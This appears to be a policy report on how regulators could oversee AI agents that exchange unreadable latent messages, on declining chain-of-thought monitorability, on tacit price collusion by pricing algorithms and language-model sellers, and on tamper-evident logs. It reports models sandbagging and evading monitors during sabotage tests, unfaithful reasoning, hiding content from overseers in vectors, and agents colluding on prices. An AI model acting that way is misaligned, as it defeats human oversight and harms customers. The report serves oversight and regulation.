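A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector and passes the vector through many layers of calculation. The last layer produces another vector, which the model uses to choose its next word. When two agents communicate in text, the sender chooses a word and discards the vector, and the receiver turns the word back into a vector. With a latent message, the sender passes vectors directly to the receiver without converting them to text.

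Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built a system called Interlat in which one agent plans and another acts. Suppose the travel company used it to pass a plan from a planning agent to one that makes bookings:

1. The planning agent works out its plan word by word. At each step, the software saves the last layer's vector just before the model chooses the word, so a plan of fifty words yields fifty vectors.
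2. The software puts the vectors between two markers that show where the message begins and ends.
3. A small trained component, the adapter, rescales the vectors into a form the second agent can use.
4. The booking agent receives its task in ordinary words, with the vectors in the place where the written plan would have been.
5. It acts, for instance by requesting the six o'clock flight. The request is an ordinary tool call, so a log can still show it.

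The receiving agent has to learn to use the vectors. Du and colleagues trained it to respond differently to the right message than to a message from another task, and to behave much as it would have after reading the plan in words. Without the adapter, the agent completed about 4% of familiar household tasks in a simulator, compared with 70% for the full system.

The planning agent in this basic version still produces words while the software collects the vectors, so a company could keep the written plan. Du and colleagues also trained a compressed version, in which the planner feeds its own vectors back into itself and sends as few as eight of them. This planner never turns its vectors into words, so there is no written plan to keep. An inspector who finds latent messages should therefore ask whether the sender also produced words.

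*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 representative works available by 15 July 2026. Some methods send the vectors with which a model first represents words, while others, like Interlat, send vectors from deeper in the model. Many send the key-value cache, the working memory that a model builds as it reads, which holds numbers for every word at every layer. The receiver can then continue as if it had read everything the sender read.

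Liu divides the process into four stages. Software extracts numbers from the sender, aligns or compresses them if necessary, transports them, and injects them into the receiver. Alignment matters because one model usually cannot use another's numbers without it. For this reason, *Agent Primitives* (2026) covers only agents that run the same model. Du and colleagues got a Llama model to use messages from a Qwen model, but they had to train it to do so.

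### What a message holds and what it costs to keep

Choosing one word from a list of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, because 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out any word on the list. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Liu gives similar figures of 15 to 17 bits for a word and more than 40,000 for a vector.

These figures are for capacity, much of which may go unused. Liu notes that a larger message can help the receiver less than a smaller one if the two models are badly aligned. But even a small fraction of 65,000 bits could carry a lot of information that nobody intended to send.

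The table shows the storage needed for about 70,000 messages, the number OpenAI's agents posted in July. The figures are based on 6 bytes per word of text and, for the cache, a model with 32 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per word at each layer. The compressed row keeps only 10 to 20% of the positions in a cache, as in work described in *KVMARK* (2026).

| Each message contains | Size of one message | 70,000 messages | Monthly cost at 3 cents per gigabyte |
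|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty words of text | 300 bytes | 21 megabytes | Under 1 cent |
| Fifty vectors | About 400 kilobytes | 29 gigabytes | About 90 cents |
| The cache for 4,000 words, compressed | 50 to 105 megabytes | 3.7 to 7.3 terabytes | 110 to 220 dollars |
| The full cache for 4,000 words | About 520 megabytes | 37 terabytes | About 1,100 dollars |

A company would barely notice the expense of storing vectors. Storing full caches would be a significant expense for a small firm, but not for a developer that runs thousands of agents. However, an investigator who had all 29 gigabytes could not read any of it.

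### Gains in speed and accuracy

The papers report gains on different models and tasks, and Liu warns against ranking the systems by them.

| System | Test | With latent messages | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat | Unfamiliar household tasks in a simulator | 65.4% completed | 62.4% with the plan in words, 62.2% with no message |
| Interlat | Mathematics problems, all levels tested | 36.9% correct | 38.4% for a model trained on full written plans |
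| Interlat | The hardest of those problems | 15.8% correct | 15.1% for the same model |
| LatentMAS | Nine sets of test questions | 2.8% better overall | Agents that exchange text |
| Activation sharing | Mathematics and reasoning | Up to 27% better | Agents that exchange text |
| Agent Primitives | Average across its tests | 12.0 to 16.5% more accurate | One agent working alone |
| Agent Primitives | The same tests | A third to a quarter of the tokens and delay | Agents that exchange text |
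| RelayCaching | Mathematics, code and general knowledge | First word up to 4.7 times sooner | Recomputing the cache |

The Interlat rows use a model with about 7 billion parameters. Liu reports the figures for the last three systems.

Interlat is best known for its speed. Sending eight vectors cut the time to produce a message from 9.19 seconds to 0.39. But with those eight vectors, the receiving agent completed only 57.5% of unfamiliar tasks, fewer than with no message. With a trained planner, producing a message took 0.20 seconds and the agent completed 60.5%, still slightly fewer than with no message. The short messages helped a little on familiar tasks.

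Accuracy gains may also have little to do with what the message contains. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by swapping messages. They gave the sender four invented names, each paired with a code word, and asked the receiver which name went with a particular code word. With the right message, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a message about unrelated pairs, it got 23 to 25% right, about what it would get by guessing among four answers. With the message from a different question, it gave the answer that message implied about 64% of the time, so in this test it was clearly using the contents.

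The result was different for ordinary test questions that the receiver could solve alone. Swapping in a message from another question changed accuracy by less than the 2.8-point gain claimed for LatentMAS over text. In a medical test, blanking the message lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a message from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have benefited from getting a well-formed message, regardless of which question it came from.

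*KVMARK* describes the accuracy gains over text as consistent. Cheng and colleagues dispute the explanation for these gains, though not that some systems score higher. A company that asks to be exempt from a language rule because latent messages make its agents more accurate should have to run the swap test first.

### Commercial use

No company appears to sell agents that exchange latent messages, and Liu still lists real-world deployment among the field's open problems. One obstacle is that Interlat needs access to the model's internal vectors, and a travel company that rents a model over the internet usually gets only text back.

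The developer that hosts the model does have the vectors. Many agents run on models from the same few developers, so the travel agent and the booking agent may well share a developer. That developer could in principle connect them with latent messages to save computing, and the companies deploying them might not notice. A deployer's contract should therefore require the developer to tell it before making such a change.

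The nearest known commercial case occurs inside a single model, so a rule about messages between agents would not cover it. OpenAI built part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with a method called recurrent depth or looped Transformers. One block of the model repeats its calculation several times, feeding the result back into itself without writing anything down. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* that studies have found such models can match standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and colleagues said they had limited the method so that the model's reasoning stays legible.

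### Written reasoning that has become harder to monitor

A model can only do so much thinking in one step, so on hard problems it writes down intermediate results and reads them back (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). This chain of thought isn't addressed to other agents, but an investigator can use it to learn why an agent sent a message, even one that nobody can read.

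In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that AI reasoning in human language is a useful but fragile opportunity for oversight. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect this opportunity.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning in unrelated text.

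OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether models could change their written reasoning on request. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

According to the safety overview, the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall. That is a fair qualification, but *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, the technical document released with the model, as finding that monitorability also fell in its standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase "substantial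 decrease" from the same document.

On 10 November, OpenAI followed this with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some changes in architecture improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. According to Inc. Russia, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

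Reasoning that people can read may still mislead them. Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about test answers in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Other researchers replied that a hint can influence the written reasoning without being mentioned, and that other measures would count many of these explanations as faithful.

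Exame also describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's violations. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, and the two models come from the same family, so they may share blind spots. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped. For regulators, the sensible precaution is to have a monitor judge the actions before it reads the agent's reasoning.

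### Tools for reading a model's internals

Current tools can show that a latent message matters and roughly what kind of task it concerns, but they cannot translate it. Du and colleagues plotted latent messages and found that those about similar tasks formed clusters. An investigator could use such a chart to sort thousands of messages by topic, but not to find out whether two agents had agreed to hide a fare.

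In the swap test, if the booking agent behaves the same way whichever message it receives, the message's contents probably didn't affect its decision. If its behaviour changes, the contents mattered, but the test doesn't show what they were.

Researchers also train probes, simple detectors that detect a particular property in a model's internal numbers. A probe might flag messages in which an agent is considering something unsafe. Someone has to decide beforehand what to look for and provide labelled examples, so a probe for fare agreements would miss an agreement about baggage fees. OpenAI is investigating monitoring these internal numbers as an alternative to relying on visible reasoning, according to Financial Express. Because this is a research aim, a regulator should not write a rule that depends on its success.

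### Four possible rules

Suppose the twelve travel companies' agents begin exchanging latent messages with the booking agent, and the cheapest fare then disappears from customers' screens. The rule in force at the time determines what the regulator can find out.

| Rule | What the regulator would have | What would still be missing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require readable language for set purposes | The agents' words about fares | Anything the words left out | Slower exchanges and more computing |
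| Store the raw message and the model version | Evidence that the developer can replay | A meaning anyone can read | Keeping old models usable |
| Require a translation and a fidelity test | A text with a measured error rate | Reliable readings of rare messages | Building and testing a translator |
| Record only who communicated and what followed | The times, the companies and the missing fare | Whether the agents discussed fares | Very little |

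#### Readable language for set purposes

A rule could require agents to write their messages in words whenever they spend money, discuss prices, pass on permission or deal with another company's agent. Agents inside one company could still use latent messages to divide up a calculation.

An inspector can check compliance with this rule without reading any messages, by looking in the company's system for the software that latent messages need. This software extracts vectors of numbers from one model and injects them into another. The weak point is hybrid messages, in which the agents exchange a harmless sentence and put the important part in the vectors. Liu suggests binding the visible text to the vectors with a cryptographic fingerprint. This would prove that the two were sent together, but not that they meant the same thing.

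#### Raw messages and the model version

Storing raw messages preserves evidence that better tools might one day interpret, but the numbers alone are not enough. Liu's list of what researchers should report is a good starting point for a rule on what else to store. It includes a fingerprint of the model, the layer and stage from which the software took the numbers, and the numbers' format, precision and positions in the sequence. The company would also need to keep the receiving agent's other inputs and the settings that control randomness, because the same message can lead to different actions.

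Replays also require someone to have kept the model. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, so storage is again cheap, but developers retire old models. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the July attack and restricted access to it. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Shutting off access was a sensible security measure, but a rule should require the developer to keep an encrypted copy and run replays under supervision. The regulator would not need its own copy.

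#### Translation with a fidelity test

A company could train a system to describe each latent message in words. The regulator would need to know whether the description is accurate, but nobody can read the original to check. One solution is to test whether a person can use the description to predict what the receiving agent does.

A regulator could adapt the swap test for this. It would pick 200 messages and, for each, show a judge the receiving agent's task and four actions it might take next. Some judges would also see the message's translation, and others would see the translation of a different message. The numbers below are invented.

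| What the judge sees | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The task only | 35% |
| The task and a translation of another message | 33% |
| The task and the right translation | 85% |

The translation in this example adds 50 points, so it carries information that the receiver uses. With 200 messages, the margin of error on the last figure is about five points either way. If judges who saw only the task had already scored 85%, the test would have shown nothing about the translation. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this could easily happen with ordinary tasks, because the receiver may not need the message. The test must therefore use cases where only the sender has the information.

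The regulator should also give the receiving agent the translation instead of the numbers and see whether it acts the same way. Du and colleagues did something similar by replacing Interlat's messages with the plans in words. Success on familiar tasks fell from 70% to 64%, so a written plan produced alongside a latent message may not fully replace it.

A good average result can hide a rare but serious failure. If one message in a thousand concerns an agreement on fares, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including one. The sample should therefore include extra messages from moments when fares, permissions or spending limits changed. Because the test measures effects on the agent's next action, it could still miss an arrangement that the agents use a month later.

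*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had previously become less monitorable. The reward needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The result suggests that developers can train for a property close to fidelity, though nobody has yet shown that the same approach works for translating latent messages.

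#### Who communicated and what followed

The lightest rule would require a company to record which two agents communicated, the time, the size of the message and the actions that followed. It works for any channel and reveals the least about customers. These records would be enough to show that the twelve agents contacted the booking agent shortly before the cheapest fare disappeared.

A log without message content would not show whether the agents had agreed to hide the fare or the airline had sold out. The rule is useful as a minimum because the regulator can use the log to decide where to request more records, but only if the companies have kept them.

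### Efficiency against oversight

When agents communicate in text, the sender writes out each word and the receiver processes it again, which takes time and money across millions of exchanges. Inc. Russia describes a similar trade-off for written reasoning. OpenAI found that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little, and is easier to oversee, but needs more computing. A company that accepts the expense of readable messages may lose customers to one that does not, perhaps in a country without a rule requiring them.

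A language rule could also leave regulators with no messages to read. Liu describes methods that train several debating agents into a single model, which removes the need for messages between them. If a rule made messages between agents expensive, companies would have a reason to merge the agents this way.

The case for the rule is that readable reasoning helps investigators work out what happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together the July attack. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that gains in capability cannot reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, because other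 companies may go further than OpenAI even if OpenAI stops.

The case for oversight is much stronger when messages cross a company boundary. Liu recommends text for these messages anyway, because companies use different models and need to be able to check what their agents agreed. A rule requiring text would therefore be a small burden on them today. It would be harder to introduce once airlines and travel companies had built their systems around latent messages.

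The efficiency case for latent messages is better inside a company, where agents often share a model and exchange long working notes. According to Liu, there is a real saving only if the computing time avoided exceeds the time spent preparing, sending and injecting the numbers. A company that can show this on its own workload should be free to use latent messages, provided it stores them with the model version and records who communicated and what followed. Messages about spending, prices and permissions should still be in words. A translation of latent messages should replace those words only after it passes a fidelity test on messages the regulator chose.

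## Coordination that leaves no message

Requiring agents to discuss prices in words has no effect on agents that never discuss prices. Two pricing programs can watch each other's prices, learn that a cut leads to a price war, and keep prices high without exchanging a message. This tacit coordination can cost customers as much as a cartel would, but a message log would show nothing unusual.

### What a seller gains and loses by undercutting

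Suppose two airlines fly from Lisbon to Berlin, each has a program that sets its fare once a day, and a seat costs 100 euros to provide. In normal competition both charge 120 euros, and neither could earn more by changing its fare while the other's stayed the same.

| Airline A's fare | Airline B's fare | Seats A sells | A's profit that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 180 | 180 | 40 | 3,200 |
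| 170 | 180 | 70 | 4,900 |
| 180 | 170 | 12 | 960 |

When both airlines charge 180 euros, A can earn an extra 1,700 euros by undercutting B for a day. But if B's program responds by dropping to 120, A has to follow, and each airline then earns 1,000 euros a day instead of 3,200. A five-day price war costs A 11,000 euros, far more than it gained.

The result depends on how fast B reacts. If B took a week to notice, A would gain 11,900 euros first, and undercutting would pay. If B reacted within an hour, A would gain only about 70 euros. Programs that check rivals' prices every few minutes can therefore keep prices high where slower human managers would undercut each other. Having more sellers makes high prices harder to maintain, because each seller gets a smaller share of the profit at the high price and can win more customers by undercutting.

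A program can learn this by trial and error. In Q-learning, an older kind of AI, the program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation. It usually charges the price with the best score and sometimes tries another at random. After each day it updates the score of the price it charged, for example like this:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × (today's profit + 0.95 × best score available tomorrow)

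The 0.95 means that a euro earned tomorrow counts as 95 cents today. Charging 180 forever is then worth 64,000 euros, while undercutting once, going through a five-day price war and returning to 180 is worth about 56,200. Suppose A's program starts with a score for undercutting that is too high, at 66,000, and its other scores are accurate. By its third attempt at undercutting, that score has fallen below 64,000, and the program goes back to charging 180.

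### Programs that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) tested this with two Q-learning programs that sold competing products in a simulated market. The programs could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the profit that a single owner of both sellers would make, they reached roughly 70 to 90%. If each airline would earn 1,000 euros a day under competition and 3,200 euros at most, 75% would be 2,650 euros.

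High prices could simply have meant that the programs had learned badly, so the economists forced one of them to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and both returned to about the old level within a few periods, the same pattern of punishment and forgiveness as in the airline example. Profits fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

The main criticism is that this learning is too slow and fragile for real businesses. The programs needed about 850,000 periods on average in the main setting, which would take about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) also points out that competitors can easily exploit such programs. It cites Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), who found that telling the programs that lower prices sell more could change the results substantially.

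### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this long training because their developers have already trained them. Companies have begun using them for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

Fish and colleagues put two language-model sellers in the same kind of simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each model received its goal, its costs and up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits. It also received notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was a computer. The sellers could affect each other only through their prices.

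The researchers ran 21 trials of GPT-4 with each of two sets of instructions. Both told it to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated that aim, and the second added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but were much higher with the first, which brought profits close to the maximum. When asked, GPT-4 under the first instructions also answered that lower prices sell more, so missing information did not cause the difference.

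To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers split the models' notes into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then restarted the runs at early points and replaced one seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. That seller charged substantially more afterward. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, because it shows that the wording changed what the model did.

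The results held when the researchers added random variation, made demand unequal, mixed different pricing algorithms and switched to GPT-5.2. But a formula still simulated the market. A real airline's agent would have longer instructions, staff who can override it, and customers who switch for reasons other than price.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) later tested a larger market, with three competing sellers. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a third leading model all kept prices above the competitive level, while most of the open-source models priced below it. Changing the instructions lowered prices for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, but not by a statistically significant amount. Regulators therefore shouldn't assume that rewording an agent's instructions will solve the problem in newer models, though a small experiment could also miss a real effect.

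*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that sellers that gave weight to future profits raised prices, while those that focused mainly on the present priced competitively. Collusion started later and became less robust as the number of sellers rose from two to five. When a language model competed with a Q-learning program, prices stayed near competitive levels for 1,000 periods, apparently because the Q-learning program could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. Fish and colleagues, however, found that prices stayed high when they mixed algorithms, so the outcome probably depends on which algorithms compete.

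Agents can also coordinate in ways other than raising prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the products between them without being told to. Two airlines could similarly divide the day, with one flying mornings and the other evenings. A regulator looking only for matching fares would miss this.

### What an investigator would find in the log

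If the two airlines kept the nine-field record described earlier, each log would contain entries such as "set fare to 180", with the counterpart and message fields blank. Logging exchanges between companies would not help either, since reading a competitor's public fare is not an exchange.

Regulators might learn more from the agents' private notes and reasoning, but in Fish and colleagues' experiment fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned price wars, and a human manager could lawfully write the same sentences. *Faithful yet Collusive* found only a weak relationship between how much each model colluded and how faithful its written reasoning was. Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and scored below the typical open-source model for faithfulness. The paper concludes that monitoring the reasoning cannot detect collusion. The weak correlation alone doesn't establish this, since a monitor might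 look for other signs, but regulators shouldn't rely on the agents' reasoning to find pricing cases.

The investigator needs other records instead:

- every price or other market action, with its exact time, as stock exchanges already keep for orders
- quantities sold and costs, because fares that rise together may reflect dearer fuel
- each version of the instructions, with the date of each change and the person who made it
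- the model version, its settings, the market data it received and any notes it kept, so that someone can run it again

Screening the prices can show where to look, although it will raise false alarms. The last two items can help explain a suspicious pattern.

### Rerunning an agent against an altered rival

Fish and colleagues tested how their agents would have responded if a competitor had cut its price, which can't be done with a human sales manager because she can't be returned to an earlier state. A regulator could adapt the method. The investigator restores A's agent to its state on a day when both airlines charged 180 euros and replaces B with a simple program that follows a script.

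In one test, the scripted rival cuts its fare to 170 for a day and then returns to 180. A competitive agent would probably match the cut or go slightly lower, while one that punishes the cut would drop far below 170, stay there for several days, and return to 180 once its rival had. In another test, the rival charges 180 whatever the agent does. A competitive agent should soon undercut it, because the rival won't retaliate. If the agent keeps charging 180, it may expect undercutting to start a price war.

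A language model's output is partly random, so the investigator would run each test perhaps 100 times with the rival cutting its price and 100 times with the rival changing nothing. If prices crash in 80 of the runs with the cut and in 5 of the runs without it, the agent is reacting to the cut. The investigator would still need to check whether the reaction is unusual, since many shops promise to match any competitor's price.

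Only an authority could easily put both airlines' real agents into one simulation, because the airlines would have to exchange confidential pricing instructions, which could break competition law. The authority could change one agent's instructions and see whether the high fares depend on them.

Reruns need the original model, which the developer may have retired, and a simulated market that resembles the real one. A capable agent might also behave differently if it recognised a test. But reruns avoid the question of whether a program intended to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that enforcement against tacit collusion among people already targets conduct, because nobody can verify what executives were thinking.

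Companies could run such tests before an investigation starts. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law what you need to know*, Britain's competition authority, the CMA, already encourages firms to be cautious with AI agents and to train staff in how competition law applies to them. A regulator that also asked firms to test their pricing agents and keep the results could compare those results with its own reruns.

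### Germany's register of fuel prices

Germany has collected the first of these records, prices with their times, since 2013. Companies that set prices at public petrol stations must report every change in the price of diesel and the two main grades of petrol within five minutes. The reports go to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the Bundeskartellamt, the German cartel office. The unit passes them on to price-comparison apps and websites for drivers.

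The register grew out of a cartel office inquiry published in 2011. The office had obtained past prices from the companies and found that one of the two largest chains, Aral or Shell, usually began a round of price increases, and the other often followed exactly three hours later. The office concluded that five companies jointly dominated the market, which it could do without proving an agreement. Since then the register has let the office follow prices as they change. Its reports have described a regular daily cycle, with higher prices in the morning and lower ones in the evening.

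Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) used the same data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software, which became widely available to German stations in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, by different amounts, or faster after a rival's change. They treated stations that changed in several of these ways as users.

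The 2020 version of their paper reported that margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost, rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations without a nearby competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted the software, but not if only one had. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, 28% is just over 2 cents. The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit the programs needing time to learn.

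This is the best evidence that the effect occurs outside simulations, but it has two main gaps. The researchers inferred which stations used software, so they may have misclassified some. If two stations bought from the same supplier, the increase could also have come from shared software rather than from separate programs adapting to each other. To account for stations choosing whether to adopt, the researchers used decisions made at chain headquarters, but a chain may change other things when it adopts software.

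One more field in the register could have resolved much of this doubt. Besides the station, fuel, price and time, each report could include whether software set the price and, if so, its supplier and version. Sales volumes and costs would also help, but reporting them within five minutes would be impractical.

The drawback of publishing prices immediately is that competitors can see them as easily as drivers can. Luco (2019) found that average margins rose when Chile required petrol stations to post prices online. A regulator could keep the detailed data to itself at first and publish it later, but then drivers couldn't use it to find the cheapest station that day.

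Airline fares would also be harder to record than petrol prices, because an online seller may charge each customer a different price, while everyone at a pump pays the same. An airline register would need the fares customers actually paid, which raises more privacy concerns than a list of posted prices.

### What competition law treats as an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires an agreement, because it prohibits only contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. British and EU law also prohibit "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. None of these laws normally punishes a company for watching a competitor's public prices and adapting to them on its own.

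The table applies these rules to the two airlines.

| What the airlines do | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Managers agree on fares, and programs enforce them | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Both give confidential data to one software supplier, which uses it to advise both | Courts have differed | Probably unlawful |
| Each separately buys the same software, which pools no confidential data | Lawful without further evidence of an agreement, according to one appeals court | Depends on how the software is used |
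| Each runs its own agent, which reacts to public fares | Probably lawful | Unsettled |

The first row describes a real British case in which two companies used software to make sure that neither undercut the other. The CMA fined one of them, and that company's managing director was disqualified from running any UK company for five years, according to the CMA's *Pricing algorithms and competition law what you need to know* (2024).

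In the leading American decision for the second and third rows, *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), a federal appeals court found that Las Vegas hotels did not break the law merely by separately licensing the same pricing software. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*, the court saw more cause for concern if competitors agree to follow the software's recommendations or if the software shares their confidential information. Lower courts have reached different conclusions about similar facts. One let a case against the landlords' software company RealPage continue, but planned to weigh the software's benefits against its harms. Another accepted that the claims against a rival supplier, Yardi, could amount to automatically illegal price-fixing.

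British authorities need less evidence when a company receives a competitor's sensitive data through a shared tool, because the CMA's guidance allows it to presume that the company used the data unless it publicly distances itself, according to Bird & Bird's *Updates from the CMA*. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026).

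The CMA is less definite about the last row. Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports that a CMA post of March 2026 warned about "predictable agents", programs whose regular reactions to the market make tacit coordination easier. According to National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets*, the CMA's paper on AI agents also identifies a risk of collusion even when the people behind the agents have agreed nothing. These warnings do not declare the conduct unlawful, and the British regulators' joint statement of October 2026 mainly explains how existing law applies to personal agents.

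### New state laws in America

California's amended competition law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, it defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more parties that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The law prohibits using one as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting its recommended price. It is also meant to help some conspiracy claims survive an early motion to dismiss.

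Two airlines that rented the same language model and gave it each other's public fares might fit the definition. They still wouldn't break the law without a conspiracy or coercion, and the statute doesn't define coercion. Connecticut's narrower rule bars certain software for setting residential rents.

New Jersey goes further, though only for rents. From 1 July 2027, its FAIR Act will prohibit software suppliers from facilitating "tacit or express agreements" that restrict competition, and will prohibit parallel pricing coordination, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections*. The Act covers systems that advise several landlords through the same or a substantially similar algorithm in a way that helps their prices move together. It might therefore cover landlords who separately use agents built on one model, but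 it does not clearly cover those whose different agents learn to avoid a price war by watching advertised rents.

### Whether coordination without agreement should be unlawful

American lawyers disagreed about this long before AI. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order companies to ignore their competitors' likely reactions, because every rational seller considers them. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high together have in effect agreed, and that the law could punish them as it punishes a cartel.

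Part of Turner's argument is weaker for programs, because a court can examine and rerun a program but can't inspect a manager's mind. Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms themselves, such as those that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, and that authorities should test for those properties. Companies would then know what to remove. The customer also loses the same amount whether the airlines' managers met in a hotel or their agents never communicated.

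The objection is that such a rule could punish ordinary competition. Matching a competitor's price cut often benefits customers, and the first days of a price war look the same whether a program is punishing a rival or competing with it. Companies may also be unable to predict what a language model will do, especially when a few words in its instructions can change its prices. There is also some reason for patience, since coordination in the experiments weakened with five sellers and broke down between some kinds of program. But many flight routes and local petrol markets have only two or three sellers.

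Not understanding the software is a poor excuse for a company that chose it. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice as saying, "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was describing what prosecutors expect of a company's compliance programme, so his remark does not mean that tacit coordination is a crime.

Regulators can also act on a market without proving that anyone broke the law. Britain has long allowed this through market investigations. Germany gave its cartel office a similar power in 2023, and the office opened its first case using it, on wholesale fuel, in 2025. This suits tacit coordination better than fines do, because regulators can change the conditions that keep prices high without deciding who is at fault.

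One possible remedy is to slow the agents' reactions to each other's prices. In the airline example, undercutting is profitable if the rival cannot respond for a week. Banning airlines from matching a fare cut for seven days would encourage lower fares, but B's customers would pay more during that week. Austria chose a milder rule for petrol in 2011, allowing stations to cut prices at any time but raise them only once a day, at noon. A regulator considering either rule for airlines could first rerun the airlines' own agents under it.

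## Keeping records trustworthy and deciding who may read them

An investigator who reruns an airline's pricing agent depends on the instructions, prices and notes that the airline saved, and the airline may have a reason to change them. Every log described so far has the same problem. Regulators need a way to tell whether somebody has altered a record, and they need rules on who may read it.

### Three linked records

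In a hash chain, each record holds a fingerprint of the record before it. Suppose an AI travel agent with a spending limit of 200 euros orders and pays for a ticket costing 230. The company's software writes three records. Real fingerprints are long codes, so this example uses a toy version that multiplies the previous record's fingerprint by 31, adds the amount in the new record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

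| Record | Content | Fingerprint of the record before | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer allows up to 200 euros | None (counts as 0) | 6 |
| 2 | The agent orders a ticket for 230 euros | 6 | 28 |
| 3 | The agent pays 230 euros | 28 | 31 |

Somebody at the company later changes the order in record 2 to 190 euros, to hide that the agent broke its limit. The fingerprint of record 2 is now 85, but record 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 28, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

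The forger can repair this by writing 85 into record 3 and changing the payment to 190 as well, which changes the last fingerprint from 31 to 12. In a long log the forger would have to rewrite every later record, but a computer can do that in seconds. The chain therefore exposes a thorough forger only if someone outside the company already knows the last fingerprint was 31.

The toy version is also easy to fool, because an order for 133 euros has the same fingerprint as one for 230. Sharif's logging format, which uses hash chains, specifies SHA-256, a standard function that turns the whole record into a 64-character code. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different records with the same code.

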